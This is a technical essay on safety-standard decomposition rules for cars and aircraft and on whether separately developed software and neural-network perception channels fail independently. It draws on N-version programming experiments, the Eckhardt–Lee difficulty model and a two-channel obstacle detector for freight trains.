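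Two components can be redundant for one requirement but not for another. Parker and colleagues study a car that brakes with electric brakes and with motors in its wheels, each supplied by a different battery. Both batteries must fail before the car loses all braking at the rear, which is an ASIL C hazard, so the batteries could be assigned levels such as B and A. But the same double failure also causes a loss of braking at all four wheels, which is ASIL D, so the batteries need a pair of levels that adds up to 4. The wheel motors can prevent a total loss of braking, but they cannot provide full braking at high speed or when their battery is full, so at those times they could not meet a requirement to brake as hard as the driver asks.

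Finding such problems by hand is difficult. The model of this braking system contains 11,573 minimal combinations of failures across six hazards, and changing the ASIL of one part affects many of them. Parker and colleagues use software to search for the cheapest valid set of ASILs. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to determine which parts are independent, but the tree includes only the shared causes that analysts put into it. Slides from the US transport department's Volpe Center make a similar objection to standard methods of safety analysis, which assume that failures are independent when they are not always.

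ISO 26262's rules already forbid the faulty steering split. Even the first edition, ISO (2011), titled clause 5 "Requirements decomposition" and described its subject as redundant requirements. Parker and colleagues argue, in effect, that a correct rule is not enough, because the lack of examples and clarity often leads to mistakes. After they wrote, the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, published in December 2018, added an annex of example architectures for decomposition and another on identifying dependent failures. These annexes address the complaint about missing examples but do not explain why two elements at ASIL B should be as good as one at ASIL D.

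Aviation has a similar problem with names. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, warn that the common term "DAL downgrading" may mislead. The aim is to recognise that a part may need less rigour because of the parts around it, not to give it less than it needs.

### The same function under both standards

Suppose an aircraft has the same arrangement of controller and guard, and unwanted hard braking would be catastrophic. The table compares the rules, assuming the engineers have shown the independence each standard requires.

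| | ISO 26262, ASIL D | ARP4754A, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted pairs | D and QM, C and A, or B and B | A and at least C, or B and B |
| Lowest level for one channel | QM | C |
| Further splits | Allowed, down to four elements at ASIL A | Always one part at A or two at B, and none below C |
| What has a level | Each safety requirement | Each function and item |
| Integration | ASIL D | Level A |

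ASIL D and level A may not be equally strict. Quéré and Baufreton leave open whether the highest levels in different industries give the same confidence. In *Comparing Automatic Allocation of Safety Integrity Levels in the Aerospace and Automotive Domains* (2016), Azevedo, Walker and colleagues applied both sets of rules to one case study and found that the same automated method could search for the cheapest valid levels under either.

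Quéré and Baufreton describe the effort for aviation software as about the same at levels A and B and much lower at level C, so a pair at A and C should cost less than a pair at level B. For cars, however, the pair at ASIL B costs less according to the scores used by Parker and colleagues, because the expensive step is from B to C.

The standards differ most in how they treat an unproven channel. Suppose the controller uses a neural network to interpret the camera images, and its developers cannot show that it meets any ASIL. A car manufacturer could give the controller QM(D) and the guard D(D). The manufacturer would then claim no safety credit for the network, and the guard would need the same ASIL as if it were the only protection. An aircraft manufacturer could not do this, because the controller would have to reach level C even with a guard at level A.

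The automotive rule makes it easier to introduce a new technology, and it makes clear how little the QM channel contributes. Its weakness is that the guard's ASIL does not depend on how often the controller is wrong. Suppose an undiscovered error makes the guard accept one false request in 10,000. If the controller makes a false request once every 1,000 hours, the car brakes without reason about once in 10 million hours. If the controller makes one every hour, the car does so about once in 10,000 hours. Both cars have the same guard and the same pair of ASILs. Engineers would therefore be wise to measure how often a QM channel goes wrong, even though its level does not require them to treat it as a safety device.

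Aviation's minimum of level C gives some confidence that the guard will not have to intervene constantly, although it does not guarantee any particular rate of intervention. However, the minimum can exclude a channel that would have made the aircraft safer, because nobody knows how to develop that channel to level C.

Other industries are even more cautious. Quéré and Baufreton found that railway and space standards give no specific guidance on using architecture to lower assurance levels, and that nuclear power station standards do not cover it at all.

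### Malfunction and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers hazards from the "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems and does not address their nominal performance, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018).

This leaves out one of the main ways a neural network can cause harm. Suppose the network in the braking controller classifies the shadow of a bridge as a lorry and requests full braking, even though the chip works, the program does its arithmetic correctly and the weights are those that training produced. ISO 26262 would apply if, for example, a memory fault had changed some of the weights or a programming mistake had turned the images upside down.

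Two other documents deal with the misjudged shadow. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, gives more specific guidance on developing and checking a network.

The distinction matters for decomposition because ISO 26262 defines independence in terms of failures. If the guard used a second camera and a second network instead of radar, both networks might mistake the same shadow for a lorry. Neither device would have a fault in the standard's sense of an abnormal condition. The engineers could analyse every dependent failure correctly and conclude that the devices were sufficiently independent, but the car would still brake for shadows. Sari and Reuss therefore propose extending the analysis to these performance shortcomings. They consider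 the whole chain of an automated car, from cameras, radar and laser sensors to the algorithms that interpret the scene and decide what to do.

A valid pair of ASILs is therefore only part of the safety argument for a network. The manufacturer also needs evidence of how often the network misjudges scenes and how often the other channel makes the same mistake.

### The third edition

ISO is now revising the standard. According to ISO, a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as software tools and change management, began on 14 October 2026, so it should end in early January 2027. Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, was still a working draft in the spring, and the comment period on that draft closed on 3 March.

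The safety company UL wrote in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it did not expect the new edition before 2027. In the Chinese version, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), UL predicted that Part 6, on software, would keep its existing requirements but adapt them to machine learning, with new guidance on handling training data. It also expected ISO to align the edition with ISO/PAS 8800. The 2018 edition and its permitted pairs remain current until a new Part 9 is published.

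## Do separately built channels fail independently?

Separately written programs fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, although a group of them is usually still more reliable than one alone. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones. This weakens the case for the lower assurance levels that ARP4754A and ISO 26262 allow for independent channels. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on conventional software, which began in the late 1970s.

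### The Knight and Leveson experiment

A multi-version programming system runs several separately written versions of a program and uses the answer that most of them give. Early supporters expected the versions to fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

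The task was a missile defence problem from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of radar points fitted inside a circle of a given size. The students all used Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program had a different set of tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

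Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with a trusted reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

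Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not on the specification.

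### Objections to the experiment

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of multi-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that UCLA's own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

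On quality, they pointed out that their programs had failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. More testing might not have helped much, because another study by Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. Inexperience did not fully explain the joint failures, since the program by someone with more than ten years of professional experience had failures that coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

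The UCLA program was longer, at 1,288 lines against an average of 554, but both are tiny by industrial standards. UCLA's specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. UCLA got different results, but it had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are different.

The reply is convincing on the main point, but the experiment used short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other applications.

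They also never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their data, groups of three voting programs had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than the average of 0.0007 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been roughly 0.000001, about 40 times lower still.

Bishop (1995) raised a different objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, that the missile task may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so if a program wrongly evaluates one condition as false, the error affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. Suppose the other conditions are all false on 1 input in 100. Errors in two programs can then show only on that same 1% of inputs, so the programs fail together 100 times more often than independence predicts, even if the errors themselves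 are unrelated.

### Later experiments

Later researchers also found gains from diversity, but the size of the gains varied widely. NASA and four universities produced 20 versions of a program for aircraft motion sensors (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Another experiment, with the avionics company Rockwell, produced 12 versions of a flight control program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write programs from instructions in ordinary language.

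The last column of the table compares an average single version with an average group of three that vote. The NASA and Rockwell figures come from Bishop.

| Experiment | Task | Versions | Reduction in failures with three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Missile interception | 27 | About 18 times |
| NASA | Motion sensors | 20 | About 4 times |
| Rockwell | Flight control | 12 | About 13 times |
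| Ron and colleagues | Missile interception | 48 | About 3 times |

The NASA figure is uncertain because the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply an improvement of about 30 times. Bishop's lower figure comes from a statistically unbiased estimate. Results also varied a lot around the averages. In the NASA experiment, at least 60% of the groups of three masked every failure, while about 10% reduced failures by a fifth or less.

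Bishop attributes the better Rockwell result mainly to better programs, which had fewer faults in common. The organisers had tightened their communication with the teams and tested the programs more thoroughly. After a second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults.

Good programmers can still make the same mistakes when they work from the same flawed specification. In the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Every fault the organisers found when they compared the three programs came from a gap or an ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults each appeared in only one program, and two each appeared in two programs.

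AI agents have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, but the versions still don't fail independently. Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original missile specification to agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code reports 424 to 426 joint failures within each of the three languages separately, so on nearly all of the 429 inputs, at least two programs in every language must have failed. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had believed was not at fault.

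*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 AI models wrote for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

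Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why separate work does not produce independent failures. Suppose a version is picked at random from all the programs that teams might have written for the task, and let q(x) be the probability that it fails on input x. The harder the input, the higher q(x) is.

The argument has three steps:

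1. On a random input, one version fails with probability E[q], the average of q over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
2. On a particular input x, two separately written versions both fail with probability q(x) × q(x), or q(x)², because neither team influenced the other.
3. On a random input, both therefore fail with probability E[q²], the average of q squared.

The variance of q is by definition E[q²] − (E[q])², so:

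E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so if some inputs are harder than others, two versions fail together more often than this, even if the teams had no contact.

The two brake computers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1% of landings are on flooded runways, where a randomly chosen computer fails with probability 0.1, and that no computer ever fails on other landings. Each computer then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of landings, or 1 in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 landing in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of landings, or 1 in 10,000. The backup reduces the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, because the main computer fails only on flooded runways,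 where the backup has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too.

This figure is an average over all the pairs that might have been built. Suppose one team in ten makes the mistake about spinning wheels, and its computer fails on every flooded runway. In 99 pairs out of 100, at least one computer doesn't have the mistake, and the pair never fails. In the remaining pair, both computers have it, and the aircraft overruns on 1 landing in 100. A manufacturer builds only one pair and cannot tell from the average which kind it has. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the same point about the 1986 data, in which some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

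Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a voting system would need to get its failure rate below 10⁻⁹ if each version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, it took 17. Extra versions can even do harm, because if more than half of all possible versions fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on that input.

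### Using different methods

Teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If versions built by method A have difficulty q_A and those built by method B have difficulty q_B, the probability that one of each fails together is:

E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

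The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In theory, then, two channels can fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the brake example, suppose 1% of landings are hard for each method, with q = 0.1 on those landings and zero on the rest. The probability that both channels fail on the same landing then depends on how many landings are hard for both methods.

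| Hard landings shared by both methods | Both computers fail on |
|---|---|
| All | 1 landing in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in 100 | 1 in a million, as independence predicts |
| None | No landings |

When the methods share half of their hard landings, 0.5% of landings are hard for both computers, and the probability that both fail is 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005. Halving the overlap therefore only halves the risk of joint failure. The covariance is 0.000049, so nearly all the joint failures still come from shared difficulty.

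A different method can also be worse. If method B's computers failed on their hard landings with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the pair with half its hard landings shared would fail on 1 landing in 10,000, the same rate as using method A twice.

Negative covariance does occur. Bishop reports that in a follow-up to the reactor project, some faults could never cause a joint failure, because one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system in advance. They also doubt that channels with different functions fail independently. For example, wheel brakes and reverse thrust work differently, but the designers of both have to decide how the aircraft will detect that it has landed, and a flooded runway might make landing hard to detect in both cases.

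### Dissimilar software in aircraft

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, surveyed accidents, standards and aircraft programmes for Britain's defence ministry. One of its cases resembles the brake example. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 flying from Shanghai to Taipei failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without any other report of this problem.

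Aircraft manufacturers have used dissimilar software cautiously. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight control computer with different processors. Each computer has one channel that controls the aircraft and another that monitors it, so there are four different programs. Airbus developed all four to the strictest software level of the time, treating the differences between them as an extra precaution rather than a reason to do less work.

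Boeing relied more on different hardware for its 777. The aircraft has three identical flight computers, each with three computing lanes that use different processors and compilers. On an earlier project, Boeing's separate software teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements, so isolating the teams could have stopped them from passing errors to each other but left errors in the requirements they all worked from.

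DO-178C allows dissimilar versions but gives them no fixed credit. As Ashmore and colleagues explain, it warns that work done before the versions diverge, such as writing shared requirements, can put the same error into all of them. It also notes that the degree of dissimilarity usually cannot be measured. Developers therefore generally use dissimilarity as protection on top of the standard's other activities. Its predecessor, DO-178B, let a company propose diversity as an alternative to some standard practices, but the company had to demonstrate the specific benefit.

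The reduction in level comes earlier, under ARP4754A, which thus gives credit for a difference between programs that developers usually cannot measure.

Ashmore and colleagues found no agreement elsewhere on how to prevent common-cause failures in software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires an analysis of common causes but gives no formula for combining protective measures. The US nuclear regulator warns that software versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. An international group of nuclear regulators says current ways of forcing diversity are based on engineering judgement, with limited support from research.

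To fill this gap, Ashmore and colleagues propose 11 criteria for judging a design. One concerns the quality of the development process. Five concern the inputs that might trigger a failure, such as a rare bit pattern, an unusual sequence of events or an unlikely flight condition. The other five concern the output, which might be missing, recognisably wrong or wrong but unnoticed, in one channel or in all of them. They rate how much eight kinds of protection help with each criterion. If one channel gives an unnoticed wrong answer, they expect dissimilar designs to help significantly. If every channel does, they expect only moderate help from dissimilar designs and more from wide-ranging tests. They call the ratings subjective, so the criteria are best used as a checklist.

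### What this means for the lower levels

ARP4754A and ISO 26262 do not multiply probabilities for development errors, so these results do not directly contradict their rules. But two level B channels can replace one at level A only if errors that defeat both are rare. In the example where flooded runways are difficult for both brake computers, the pair fails one-tenth as often as either computer alone, instead of one-thousandth as often. Two level B computers could then fairly replace one at level A only if moving from B to A reduced failures by no more than a factor of ten, and nobody has measured that reduction.

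Extra versions may also help less as the individual programs become more reliable. Van der Meulen and Revilla concluded this in 2006 after studying more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, according to Ashmore and colleagues. Hobbyists wrote most of those programs, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to software at levels A and B.

The mathematics supports aviation's limit on repeated splitting. In the flooded runway example, four separately built computers would all fail on 1 landing in a million, rather than the 1 in a trillion expected if they failed independently. ISO 26262's permission to replace one ASIL D element with four at ASIL A is harder to defend, unless engineers can show that the four tend to fail under different conditions. The experiments also support ARP4754A's rule that separate item designs cannot lower the level of the function itself.

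Testing the finished channels cannot show manufacturers whether they fail independently, just as it cannot show whether a single program is reliable enough. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. Knight and Leveson could reject independence only because their programs failed often enough for them to count the failures.

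Engineers can still look for conditions that are hard for both channels. They could list the difficult conditions for each channel separately, then test both channels on every condition on either list. The results would be better evidence of independent failure than a record showing that the two teams never communicated. The inputs that are hard for a neural network may well differ from those that are hard for conventional logic, but engineers would have to measure this too. The case for a pair would be different if one channel were simple enough to contain no errors.

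## What could make a neural network and a conventional channel fail together?

A neural network and a conventional channel can fail together when equipment they share, such as a camera or power supply, fails, or when the same mistake or difficult scene causes errors in both. Engineers have established remedies for most shared equipment, but not for errors in reference data that both teams used or for objects that are hard to detect by any method. These objects probably matter most, because recent measurements show that perception systems with quite different designs still miss many of the same ones.

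Aviation's common cause analysis and ISO 26262's dependent failure analysis are the two standard ways to look for shared causes of failure. Suppose an aircraft has two channels that watch for vehicles ahead while it taxis. One feeds camera images to a neural network. The other uses a hand-written algorithm that measures the brightness of the taxiway and reports a vehicle wherever a large enough patch stands out from the surface. The aircraft brakes if either channel reports a vehicle, so it hits the vehicle only if both miss it. Assume that assessors class such a collision as catastrophic.

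### Common cause analysis in aviation

Common cause analysis has three parts. AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction*, a guide from an aviation training company, describes the first two. Zonal safety analysis examines each zone of the aircraft for poor installation, interference between systems and maintenance errors. If both cameras are in the nose, analysts might find a pipe that could leak onto both connectors. Particular risks analysis studies events from outside the systems, such as fire, lightning or a bird strike, one at a time. For example, one bird could break both cameras if they are mounted side by side.

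The third part, common mode analysis, checks whether a failure or an error could affect several components that the engineers had assumed were independent. For example, both channels might use the same wrong camera height and misjudge which part of the image is taxiway. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, from common cause failures. If lightning froze one channel and restarted the other, the failures would have a common cause but not a common mode. Failures due to the wrong camera height would have both a common cause and a common mode.

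Regulators disagreed for years about how to treat development errors in this analysis. Experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities met between 2022 and 2025 to agree on an approach for large transport aircraft. Their report, the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, distinguishes error minimisation (developing a system carefully enough that few errors remain) from error tolerance (designing it so that a remaining error does not cause a catastrophe). Manufacturers need both and cannot substitute one for the other. This is slightly at odds with ARP4754A, which allows lower levels for independent channels and so accepts somewhat less minimisation in return for more tolerance.

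For the taxiing aircraft, the engineers would start from the catastrophic outcome, in which neither channel reports a vehicle, and draw a tree of the mistakes that could lead to it. They would list every mistake that could affect both channels, including those the design already protects against, and record what each protection covers and what it leaves open. Using different compilers, for example, protects against a fault in one compiler but not against an error in the requirements. The engineers would not assign probabilities to these mistakes. They would have to justify any remaining gaps to the regulator, and the four authorities accept that full protection may be impractical in very complex systems such as electronic flight controls.

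The level of detail affects what the engineers find. If they drew "image processing" as a single box, they could overlook a lens-correction program that both channels use. If they broke the system into hundreds of pieces, each might look simple and free of errors, and they could overlook mistakes in how the pieces work together.

### Dependent failure analysis in cars

ISO 26262's dependent failure analysis addresses much the same problems for a car with a similar pair of channels. Engineers look for common-cause and cascading failures, then show that the design prevents each one or limits its effects. For instance, the network might use so much of a shared processor's time that the algorithm falls behind.

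The analysis covers malfunctions but not the misjudgements of a working network, which are repeatable, like development errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. It can still have a failure probability, which is the total frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong.

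The same reasoning applies to a pair of channels. Each channel misses the vehicle in some scenes. The two are independent if those scenes overlap no more than chance would predict, and a list of shared components cannot show whether they do.

### The shared causes in turn

**Requirements.** Both teams start from a description of what the system must detect. If that description omits baggage trailers, trailers may go unlabeled in the training images, and the algorithm's minimum object size may exclude them too. The four authorities warn that writing one requirement in two formats, such as text and a diagram, does not make the functions independent. They recommend that the second function behave differently and more simply, and use fewer sensors. For example, the algorithm could report anything that stands out from the taxiway, whatever its size. It would catch the trailer but also stop the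 aircraft for puddles.

If both channels share a camera, a dirty lens blinds both. A second camera solves that, but low sun could dazzle both cameras at once. Radar would still work in low sun, although it has its own difficulties.

The two channels could fail together if they share a preprocessing program, which may correct lens distortion and shrink each image before either channel receives it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, warns that redundancy may not help when frozen images or delays corrupt sensor data before a system combines it. Both channels might keep examining an old picture of an empty taxiway. Because the preprocessing program is conventional logic, engineers can either give each channel its own version or develop a shared one to level A.

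Separate circuit boards and power supplies protect against random faults, but not against a design error in a type of chip that both boards use. The authorities assess complex processors and programmable chips for development errors, but not resistors and other simple parts.

Both teams may use the same tools, such as a compiler or a software library for reading image files. If the library swaps two colours, both channels receive the wrong ones. Developers can use different tools or check the tools' output.

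**Environment.** Heat, vibration and lightning can damage equipment, and manufacturers have long tested for them. Fog is harder to guard against because it leaves the equipment working but removes the contrast that both channels need. The operator can forbid taxiing with this system in fog, but the ban works only if the crew or a sensor recognises the fog in time.

**Reference data** are images in which people have marked the vehicles. One team trains the network on them, and the other uses them to set the algorithm's brightness threshold and test the result. Suppose the people marking the images overlooked vehicles half hidden behind a wing. Training would then push the network towards ignoring such vehicles, and tuning might shift the algorithm's threshold so that it tends to miss them too. Testing would not expose the problem, because it would count these misses as correct answers. The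 conventional channel can therefore pick up errors from the network's training data.

Both channels can miss a vehicle that is far away, partly hidden or the same grey as the taxiway, even if nobody has made a mistake. As the covariance result shows, hard inputs like these make joint failures more common than they would be if the channels failed independently.

| Shared cause | Main remedy | Is it established? |
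|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Rigorous checks; a different function for the second channel | Partly, because two channels that must detect the same object always share some requirements |
| Sensor | A second sensor, preferably of another type | Yes for breakdowns, partly for scenes that both sensors capture badly |
| Preprocessing | Separate programs, or one at the highest level | Yes |
| Processor and power | Separate boards and supplies, different chips | Yes |
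| Tools | Different tools, or checks on their output | Yes for compilers, less so for training software |
| Environment | Equipment tests, limits on operation, different types of sensor | Yes for damage, partly for poor visibility |
| Reference data | Separate collection and labelling | No, because there is no accepted measure of how separate the data must be |
| Hard inputs | Measurement of how often both channels miss the same object | No |

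### A conventional and a neural channel on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examines a two-channel obstacle detector for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. Each has its own camera, circuit board, power supply and wiring, and no link connects them. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and reports a fault if the channels keep disagreeing. Unless the voter is faulty, the detector misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it.

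The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, or about one in 1,100 years of continuous running. From published results, Gleirscher and colleagues judged that neither kind of channel could yet miss fewer than 2% of obstacles. Their worked example assumes 4% for each. It also assumes two demands a day, where a demand is an encounter with an obstacle or with badly degraded images. The calculation then goes as follows:

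1. Both channels in a module miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of demands, or 1 in 625.
2. Two demands a day is 2/24 per hour, so one module misses 0.0016 × 2/24 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour. This is about 1,300 times the target.
3. Three modules, each with a differently trained network and different conventional software, all miss 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ of demands. The train stops unless all three agree that the track is clear.
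4. The full system therefore misses 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ obstacles per hour, about 290 times better than the target.

The paper gives the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which does not follow from its inputs. One demand a day instead of two would give roughly that figure. The error does not affect the final result, which uses the correct 0.0016.

Gleirscher and colleagues did consider some shared causes, such as fog, snow or a sandstorm spoiling the images from every camera. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images are blank or full of noise, and the train then makes an emergency stop. They also acknowledge that EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They would therefore rely on UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which allows for errors left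 over from imperfect training.

Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so their false alarms add up. More seriously, the result comes from multiplying six miss rates of 4%, which is valid only if all six channels fail independently.

### How much overlap can the result survive?

Suppose first that the three modules are independent of one another, but that within each module the conventional channel misses a fraction c of the obstacles that the network misses. Each module then misses 0.04c of demands, and the system meets its target only if:

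(0.04c)³ × 2/24 ≤ 10⁻⁷

This gives c ≤ 0.27, so the system fails to meet the target if the conventional channel misses more than about 27% of what the network misses. If the channels were independent, that share would be 4%, so the system can still meet the target with nearly seven times as much overlap as independence implies.

| Assumption | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the target |
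|---|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| Modules independent, c = 10% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 19 times lower |
| Modules independent, c = 27% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | About equal |
| Modules independent, c = 50% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 times higher |
| Modules independent, c = 100% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 53 times higher |
| Channels independent within each module, but all modules fail together | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times higher |

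Overlap between the modules is much more harmful. To meet the target, when one module misses an obstacle, the other two must both miss it no more than about once in 1,300 times. If one obstacle in 800,000 is of a kind that defeats all six channels, those obstacles alone account for all the misses the target allows.

Difficult light could easily make the channels fail together, as flooded runways did with the two brake computers. Suppose that 10% of obstacles appear in poor light, and that each channel misses 40% of those and none in good light. Each channel still misses 4% overall, but all six miss the same obstacle in 0.1 × 0.4⁶ = 0.0004 of cases, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 340 times the target.

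The independence of the modules is also the harder assumption to defend, because each module's camera, network and conventional program do the same job as those in the other two. Different training and software may reduce how often the modules fail together, but the whole system could tolerate hardly any such failures.

### Do different pixels mean independent failures?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to show that the two channels of a module are independent. For each test image, an existing method maps the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, with one map for the network and one for the conventional program. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed combinations of two variables depart from what independence predicts, then compares the maps over all the images. If the maps are dependent, the developers retrain the network on other data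 or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from running the test.

Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that if the maps are independent, the misses are independent too. That would follow if each map fully determined whether its channel missed the obstacle. But a map shows only where the essential pixels are, not how bright they were or whether the channel's answer was right. Suppose the network relies on an obstacle's texture, while the conventional program relies on the place where the obstacle hides the rails. The two would use different pixels, but dusk could make both fail.

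The test might also reject good pairs. When an obstacle is on the left of the image, two channels that work well should both rely on pixels on the left, so their maps will tend to be correlated. A pair that passed easily might include a channel whose output depended little on the obstacle. A chi-squared test can also miss a real dependence if the sample is too small.

Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct, and it is quite practical within one module. In 1,000 representative images of obstacles, each channel would miss about 40. Independent channels would both miss one or two, while channels at the 27% limit would both miss about 11. But to show with 95% confidence that the full system meets the target, engineers would need about 2.5 million encounters in which at least one of the six channels found the obstacle. At two encounters a day, one train would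 take about 3,400 years to collect them.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, concluded that for automated cars, proving that the channels' errors are sufficiently uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for life-critical software.

### Measured overlap between perception models

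Gottschalk and colleagues also used chi-squared tests to check whether the networks' failures were independent. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects, and varied the training data, network structure and starting weights. The tests rejected independence for every pair. The correlation between failures ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means they always coincide.

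For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately:

ρp + p²

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term larger than the second once p is below 1%. At that correlation, adding the second channel cuts failures by at most a factor of 100, however reliable both channels are. For the railway module, the 27% limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. At a correlation of 0.57, the lowest in these experiments, the three-module system would miss about 11 times as many obstacles as its target allows, even if the modules were independent of one another.

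Training the two networks on separate images made the most difference, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to about 0.58. Changing the networks' structure had almost no effect. These results support the concern about shared reference data, although the separate images still came from one collection. Gottschalk and colleagues could also remove the correlation by penalising the networks during training for making the same mistakes, but this made each network less accurate.

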